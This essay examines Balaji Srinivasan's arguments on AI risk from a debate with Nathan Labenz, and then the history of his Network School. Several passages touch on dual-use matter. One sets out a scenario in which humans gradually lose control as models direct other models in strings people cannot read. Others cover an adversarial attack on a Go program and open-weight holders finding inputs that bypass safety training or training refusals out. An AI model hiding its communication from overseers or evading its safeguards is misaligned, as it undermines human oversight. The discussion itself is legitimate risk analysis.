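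Srinivasan also argued that workers, unlike a person's hand, have interests of their own and will refuse an order that hurts them badly enough. A hand does what its owner wants because it lives or dies with the owner. In his account, if a chief executive and one employee can each win or lose, there are four possible outcomes, and with n people there are 2^n. An AI directing a thousand people would face a thousand such conflicts of interest, whereas drones would obey.

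The arithmetic is correct but doesn't measure the difficulty. A firm with a thousand staff also has 2^1000 possible outcomes, and it coordinates them through wages and supervision. Bitcoin has no chief executive and still pays strangers around the world to maintain it. Workers who did not know the purpose of an order would also have no reason to refuse it.

Srinivasan added that by the time there were enough robots to be dangerous, their owners would control them with separate private keys, so no AI could command them all. This fits badly with his off switch. If a manufacturer can update a billion devices at once, so can anyone who gets hold of its signing key. Separate keys would make both a mass hijacking and a mass shutdown harder.

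### Amplified intelligence

Srinivasan thought "artificial intelligence" was a misleading name and preferred "amplified intelligence", because he saw AI as a tool that multiplies its user's ability. He considered it the latest stage in a long history of humans using technology to do the body's work. Cooking let our ancestors do part of their digestion outside the body, which left more energy for the brain, and clothes and stone tools did the work of fur and claws. When Labenz asked him to imagine an AI as capable as Elon Musk that anybody could copy, Srinivasan replied that a human would still be typing into it, so the world would merely gain another 20 or 30 people like Musk.

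Labenz thought the typing was temporary. He said a programmer could already run a model in a loop where it takes a goal, makes a plan, acts, reads the result and tries again. The agents of 2023 usually got stuck, but he believed this was because they weren't capable enough, not because their design was missing a piece.

The 2025 essay still describes agents that cannot "set complex goals, or properly verify outputs", so people have to set the goals and check the results. By December 2026 models often finish software tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more. A person usually still chooses the goal, but this is closer to delegation than to amplification, and a manager who delegates a day's work may not understand much of what comes back. Srinivasan allowed for such a change in an earlier version of his list, in Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI* (2025), where he wrote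 that everything could change if AI that prompts, checks and copies itself in the physical world "really gets going". AI has since begun to do the prompting and some of the checking, but not the physical copying.

Labenz's best evidence that the human partner might become a hindrance was a Google study, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), which used 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of the twenty participating American specialists in internal medicine read each case, and both first listed up to ten possible diagnoses without help. Then one, chosen at random, got search engines and reference works, while the other got those and an AI, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra medical training. The AI also made a list by itself, using only the text of each case, while the doctors could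 also see scans and tables.

| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis in first place | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Doctors with the AI | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |

"The human makes the AI worse," Labenz concluded. The figures support him, but less strongly than the last column suggests. The AI had instructions to list at least ten diagnoses, while doctors using it listed 7.6 on average, and a longer list is more likely to include the right answer. The gap is only four points for the diagnosis ranked first. The doctors were also new to the tool, and the cases were puzzles in which someone else had already examined the patient and collected the clues. McDuff and colleagues were "very cautious" about drawing conclusions for an AI working alone.

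Srinivasan answered that the doctor was still prompting the AI, and that the result meant cheap medicine and lower fees for doctors. That is probably true, and Labenz wanted cheap medicine too, but he worried that a hospital or company would have a reason to remove the person from the loop if keeping them there cost money and made the results worse.

### Losing control slowly

Labenz's core argument, which drew on the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, was that people could lose control of AI gradually. It did not depend on an AI suddenly becoming all-powerful, and he noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of that fear, had come to see progress as more gradual than he once expected. In the scenario Labenz described, AI systems take over more and more of production over ten years, or perhaps a hundred. Models direct other models and exchange long strings of numbers that people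 cannot read. Engineers could require them to communicate in ordinary language, but that would slow them down. People first lose track of what is going on and later find that they cannot change it. Labenz did not predict this outcome, but he thought it likely enough to take very seriously.

He also had an answer to the question about actuators. Humans hunted some large animals to extinction with spears, but most of the extinctions they cause now happen because people want the land or timber for something else.

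Srinivasan took this to be a point about unemployment. He expected something like it to happen, and compared it to the collapse of farm work in America, which employed about 40% of the population in 1900. The country survived, so he placed the whole scenario in the "normal world". But the farm workers found other jobs that machines could not do, and they kept voting, owning property and running the government. A species that loses its habitat has no similar alternative. Srinivasan's argument required people to keep control of land, energy and law after they had stopped being useful, but he did not explain why they would.

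Others have given better answers than Srinivasan's. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology, points out that chess computers have been vastly better than people for years, yet there is no sign of them taking over the world championship. People like watching people play, so they keep the event for themselves. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy, which depends on what humans value, and adds that legislators and institutions can choose to give up some efficiency for safety and autonomy. That may well be right, but it does little to support Srinivasan's case, because he thought legislators should not be trusted with that choice.

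### Many gods

Srinivasan thought the fear of AI was a modern version of a biblical fear. He compared a well-known thought experiment, in which a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal turns everybody into paperclips, to the story of God turning Lot's wife into a pillar of salt. He called AI safety writing "Abrahamic" because it imagines one all-powerful being. He instead expected "polytheistic AI", in which America, China, India and eventually many smaller communities would each build their own AI god, perhaps one that looked like Jesus or Lee Kuan Yew, with engineers as its priests. These gods would fight a "war of the gods", but each would depend on its human worshippers to survive.

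This account of where the idea came from may be true, but it doesn't bear on whether the idea is correct. Polytheism is not especially reassuring either, since mortals suffer in the Trojan War when the gods take sides.

In posts from November 2023, which a reader of Uncharted Territories summarised for Pueyo, Srinivasan argued that China's existence alone guaranteed at least two advanced AIs, and that physical friction would stop the first from taking over before others could balance it. He thought the best hope of keeping AI in line with human wishes was many open-source systems that competed and cooperated with one another.

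Later that month Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, discussed the same idea under the same name. He found it interesting but feared that it was "an inherently unstable equilibrium" (quoted in Nielsen, 2023, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*). Buterin had found it hard to keep several rival groups strong within Ethereum, and many ordinary markets drift towards monopoly. If AIs can improve themselves, the strongest may pull ahead quickly, and once AIs are stronger than people, nobody can restore the balance. Nielsen agreed, because information businesses often end with one winner.

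Three years later, the evidence favors Srinivasan on this part of the argument. Several companies in two countries make strong models, and none has pulled far ahead of the others. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) gives reasons to expect this to continue, including physical limits on hardware and diminishing returns to intelligence. Buterin's fear depends on self-improvement that puts one system far ahead of all others, which nobody has yet publicly observed. But the balance has lasted only three years, among systems that people can still switch off, so it is limited evidence about systems that people could not switch off.

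Buterin also wrote that, even if no AI wins, competition will lead civilisations in which humans "take a back seat" to outperform those in which humans insist on staying in charge. Having many AIs makes this problem worse. A community that keeps a person involved in every decision will be slower than its rival, and will feel pressure to stop doing so. Srinivasan's balance of power between factions could hold even if every faction handed its decisions to machines.

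For this reason, Buterin treated something like amplified intelligence as a goal people would have to work for. He wanted developers to build tools that extend human thought, including brain-computer interfaces, so that people stay involved at each step. Srinivasan described this partnership between people and AI as the natural condition of AI. According to Bitcoinist, Buterin had concluded by January 2025 that building good things was not enough and that "we also have to slow down the bad" through regulation that powerful people would dislike.

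### Open weights and the Go program

Srinivasan's most original suggestion, which he called a conjecture, was that "open weights means safety". Anyone can download a model's open weights and use them to search for adversarial inputs, which make the model fail badly, as when a slightly altered picture of a giraffe registers as a dog. He suggested that an AI with open weights would therefore always have some "power words" that could make it shut down.

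The idea came up because Labenz had mentioned an attack on a Go program. In "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo, a program much stronger than any human. (Labenz called it AlphaGo.) Their opponent played Go badly but won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger, though a decent amateur would have. Extra training against the attack did not remove the weakness, and Labenz said he knew of no demonstrably robust AI design.

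This supports half of the conjecture, that very capable systems can have stupid weaknesses and that access to a system helps people find them. But KataGo kept running after the Go researchers made it lose a game. No one has shown that every model has an input that would disable it, or that people could get a hostile system to read one. The system or its operators could retrain a private copy whose weights nobody else had. Attackers with a model's weights can also use the same kind of search to find words that make it ignore its safety training, as Labenz mentioned, or they can simply train the refusals out.

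Srinivasan also argued that "proliferation is good because if everybody has 1, then nobody has an advantage". Labenz answered that he did not oppose open release in general. He thought Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published that July, had been good for safety because outside researchers could study its inner workings. But he feared what would happen when much stronger models spread the same way.

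Labenz's later comparison with sending a virus-altering kit to every home is the right test of Srinivasan's claim. Nobody would have an advantage over their neighbours, but one careless or malicious owner could still start a pandemic. A balance of power deters only people who fear retaliation and can be identified. Nielsen writes of "recipes for ruin", technologies that are easy to make and able to wreck a civilisation, and he doubts that anything except ignorance can govern them. Nobody knows whether AI will produce any. If it does, it would be bad to discover them in a model with open weights, because no company can send an update to copies that strangers have put on their own machines and disconnected from the internet.

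## The conferences and the Network School

Srinivasan held the first Network State Conference in Zaandam, just outside Amsterdam, on 30 October 2023, by coincidence the same day President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Tickets cost $99. In *Network State Conference 2023*, Srinivasan asked people to come and build a "parallel establishment" of new media, schools, laboratories and towns, because he no longer trusted Western governments to keep the banks open or the power on. He also welcomed people who would rather reform the existing system from within, calling them "aspiring Satyas", presumably after Satya Nadella, the chief executive who revived Microsoft. That was an odd choice, since ten years earlier he had used Microsoft as his example of an institution that its own employees could not reform.

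The second conference took place in Singapore on 22 September 2024. A seat again cost $99, and watching online was free. Srinivasan (2024), in *The Network State Conference*, said its purpose was to build "technodemocracy", a word he did not define there. Buterin spoke at both events. Other speakers at the first included the journalist Glenn Greenwald, the economist Tyler Cowen and Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator. The second included Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, the historian Niall Ferguson and Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who is trying to stop himself ageing.

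More than 3,000 people registered for the first conference, more than 6,000 for the second and more than 8,000 for a third in 2025, according to Network School's *Network State Conference 2025*. These are the organiser's own figures, and many people who register for an event with a free stream don't attend in person. The event page for the second conference, Network School's *Network State Conference* (2024), shows a counter reading "6,517 Went", but that is so close to the number of registrations that it probably includes people who signed up to watch at home. Srinivasan wrote that "thousands" attended the first conference in person, without giving an exact number.

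The programmes also offer a rough count of startup societies. The 2023 programme for Zaandam, *The Network State Conference*, has 17 entries under "Parallel Societies", and the 2024 programme for Singapore has 19. Both numbers are too high because some entries aren't societies. The 2024 list includes Solana, a blockchain, and Henley, a firm that helps wealthy people acquire second passports. Pronomos, on both lists, is a fund that invests in new cities. The only other names on both lists are Cabin, Próspera and Zuzalu. Of the real places, Culdesac is a car-free housing development in Arizona where people rent homes, and Próspera is a zone in Honduras with many of its own rules.

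### Pitches, and one accelerationist

*The Network State conference @Taets, Zaandam (30 Oct 2023)* (2023), a first-hand account from the Institute of Network Cultures, an Amsterdam research centre, describes the day as "just a long series of business pitches without reflections or discussions". Buterin and the Winklevoss twins, who own a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared only on recorded video. The twins basically said they disliked regulation because lawyers cost them so much.

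The timetable supports the complaint about pitches. It fits 39 slots into five hours and forty minutes, an average of less than nine minutes each even before allowing for Srinivasan's opening and closing addresses. It sets no time aside for questions, though the Singapore programme ended with an hour of audience questions. Srinivasan might not mind the talks being called pitches, since he had invited people to come and invest in the founders they heard.

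The same writer accuses the movement of "blockchain colonialism". Many of the projects were membership resorts on cheap tropical coasts, and the writer expected them to raise prices and push out local people, but gives no example of this happening. The writer also found speakers vague about what membership would cost, which is a fair criticism of a movement that says anybody can opt in.

Neither programme has a session on AI. In 2023 "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of a founder of effective accelerationism, had a slot under the heading "Parallel Laws", alongside Tan and a promoter of charter cities. The 2024 programme lists no one as an accelerationist. The programmes give only names and organisations, so other speakers may well have discussed AI. Medicine had its own session in both years, and the Institute of Network Cultures found that the one in Zaandam was mostly about extending life in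 places outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

The conferences did little to promote AI acceleration, though they gave it a platform once. They drew some of the same investors and founders as AI acceleration did, who shared a dislike of regulators. Appearing on stage is weak evidence of a speaker's views on AI. Buterin, who spoke every year, feared superintelligence, but his video for the first conference was about a party in Montenegro.

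### Ninety days in Forest City

Srinivasan opened the Network School on 23 September 2024, the day after the Singapore conference. He announced, "We got an island," but he had only a hotel on one of the man-made islands of Forest City, in the Malaysian state of Johor, less than an hour from Singapore. The Chinese developer Country Garden had planned the city with companies owned by Johor's sultan. Venis (2026) writes in *No Country for Tech Bros* that they meant it for 700,000 people, but building stalled within a few years.

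The school began as a 90-day pilot. In *The Network School*, Srinivasan said it was for "dark talent", able people whom established institutions overlook, including Indian engineers, African founders and Latin American libertarians. Applicants needed a remote job or savings. Rent was $1,000 a month with roommates or $2,000 alone, and residents paid for their own food and flights. The resorts pitched in Zaandam had looked much more expensive, but most people in the places he named still could not afford the school.

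Estimates of the Network School's first intake vary. Ang (2026), in *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron*, puts it at around 100, and a former resident, whyflaneur, in *3 Months Inside Network School*, puts it at about 200. The best figure is 128, which Srinivasan gives as the number of places in *Network School 2025*. He says more than 4,000 people from over 80 countries applied. The school also took visitors by the day and the week, which may explain the higher estimate.

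Srinivasan summed up the routine as "learn, burn, earn, and fun". Residents were to solve a problem each day, and a supervisor would record their success as a token in their cryptocurrency wallets. They exercised with a trainer, ate meals based on Johnson's diet, and could compete for daily prizes of $1,000 for open-source software, AI content and small tasks. Srinivasan later said that the exercise, the fun and the friendships had gone well, but that the daily lessons and prizes had gone less well, because easy ones bored the serious engineers and hard ones put off everybody else.

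The school taught AI as a set of tools. In the pilot, residents might show that they understood a new AI program by posting something made with it. For 2025 Srinivasan planned workshops for "power users" and contests for programmers to build things with Midjourney, an image generator, or Ollama, which runs open-weight models on a person's own computer. He also wanted to use AI to turn job advertisements into exams. All this puts "amplified intelligence" into practice. Neither announcement mentions that AI might be dangerous.

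The pilot completed the first of the book's seven steps, forming an online community with ambitions, and a good part of the third, meeting in person and building trust. Prizes paid in cryptocurrency were a small start on an internal economy. The school departed from the book at the fourth step, crowdfunding property. Srinivasan endowed the school with money he credited to Bitcoin, and the residents were tenants. He hoped that a paid waiting list, like the deposits Tesla took for its Model 3, would later help finance a permanent campus for more than a thousand people. Copies of that campus around the world would have been the fifth step. He did not attempt the last two steps, a census and diplomatic recognition.

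The school also did not have one commandment. Srinivasan wanted people who believed in "technology, harmony, internationalism, and capitalism", which looks more like the party platforms he had criticised in the book than a single rule such as a ban on sugar. He wrote of reviving democracy with "digital polities and verifiable votes", but he gave residents no formal say in running the school. They could put on their own events, while his team would organise as much as it could centrally. The lack of a formal say hardly matters for a three-month stay, but it would matter a great deal in a country.

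### From a year-long programme to closure

The school reopened on 1 March 2025 as a year-long programme with 256 places, although whyflaneur says residents could stay for as little as a month. Membership now started at $1,500 a month, including meals. According to the Network School site, fellows received $100,000 in funding and had to live on the campus for a year. The community later grew to several hundred people at a time. Outsiders found it hard to visit. Venis flew from New York to Singapore for the 2025 conference, which anyone could watch online, but could not get into the school. Most descriptions of life there therefore come from Srinivasan or from people who chose to join.

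Malaysia's federal government was friendly to the school at first. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, visited on 17 April 2026 and praised it in an online post, which he took down after criticism, as MalaysiaNow (2026) reported. Srinivasan reportedly pitched a prototype visa system that would give the school's residents faster approval and longer stays.

The trouble began on 10 July, when an advertisement placed the school on a "man-made island near Singapore" without naming Malaysia. People online worked out the location and alleged that Israelis were living there on second passports. Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with Israel and generally bars holders of Israeli passports. But an Israeli who enters on another country's passport breaks no law, as The Straits Times' *Network School in Forest City ordered to cease operations* (2026) explains.

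On 16 July Srinivasan asked for a meeting with the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. Malaysiakini, a Malaysian news site, summed up his message in the headline *'Give us assurances or lose our capital'* (2026). Four days later Gobind said the school had followed all procedures, but that its business licences were a matter for the state. Immigration officials found no evidence that anyone had misused a passport. The local council still closed the school on 21 July.

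The council gave reasons unrelated to Israel. Inspectors had visited four times in nine days and found that the company had no business licence for one unit, was using another for activities that its office licence did not cover, and had put up a sign that differed from the approved design. Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, said that no company could stand above "the sovereignty of the country's laws". The breaches may all have been real, but the school had been open for nearly two years, and it is hard to believe that the council would have inspected it four times, or closed it overnight, without the row over passports.

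### Astana

On 22 July, the day after the council's decision, Srinivasan signed a memorandum of understanding with Kazakhstan. He promised a campus with quick visas. The Vibes' *Network School moves to Kazakhstan* (2026) reported that the agreement covered educational programmes on AI. On 27 July he met the prime minister to discuss a "Network City" in the lake district of Burabai, which private investors would fund. Birbayeva's *Kazakhstan Advances Regional AI Ambitions Through New Technology Hub* (2026) describes it as a community with courses, shared offices and conferences.

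The Astana branch officially opened in early September at the government's AI centre, with the minister for AI present, according to Astana TV's *Network School Астанада ресми түрде іске қосылды* (2026). By November, Srinivasan had met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who welcomed the launch and thanked him for supporting an AI film festival, according to Birbayeva's *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch* (2026). The Network School site now displays a post in which a member praises the Kazakh government's support and quotes a fellow diner who called the government "shockingly competent".

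Kazakhstan is also an unexpected refuge for someone who wanted an alternative to both Washington and Beijing, because that same summer it became a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body China had proposed for governing AI.

### Did exit work?

CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026) concludes from the closure that a would-be digital state depends on the government whose land it occupies. The details strengthen this conclusion. A federal minister had said the school followed the rules, and investigators had cleared it of the original charge, but it still lost its campus over an office licence and a sign. Srinivasan had accepted in his book that local law applies until a community wins recognition, so in principle the closure should not have surprised him. In practice, the school seems to have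 had no protection except the goodwill of officials, who withdrew it in eleven days.

A defender of Srinivasan could reply that exit is meant for situations like this. One government turned hostile, another made an offer by the next day, and the school reopened about six weeks later, which is fast even if the talks with Kazakhstan probably began before the closure. The episode also shows that some governments will compete for a few hundred programmers and investors, as he had long predicted.

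But it was mainly Srinivasan who exited. His money, name and plans moved easily, while some residents told CNA, in *'Hopes dashed'* (2026), that they were cutting short their stays and going home. Srinivasan had advertised a sunny island near one of Asia's best airports, but Astana is some 6,000 kilometres away and among the coldest capitals in the world. The threat to leave did not help the school in Malaysia either. Exit was supposed to amplify voice, but Johor's leaders evidently minded the controversy more than losing his capital.

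Exit should be easier online, where people don't have to move physically. In 2023, Srinivasan named Farcaster, a social platform, as one of the networks building parallel media. Its design is meant to let people take an account from one app to another. People still protested bans on the platform in October 2026, which is what Hirschman calls voice.

The first reading therefore explains more of what happened. After leaving Johor, the school had a second host, whose officials can withdraw their support as Johor's did. The school could also move easily, because its members needed little more than laptops, bedrooms and a gym. A company training a leading AI model in a friendly jurisdiction could not move its data centre and power supply in six weeks, so its host would have much more leverage over it.

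No startup society has gained diplomatic recognition from any government. Próspera came closest to having powers of its own, but it got them from a Honduran law and has since been in a legal battle with the Honduran government. The Network School in Johor was a company with a business licence. Kazakhstan's president and ministers have treated Srinivasan as a valued investor and have discussed plans with him for a privately financed technology hub on Kazakh territory.
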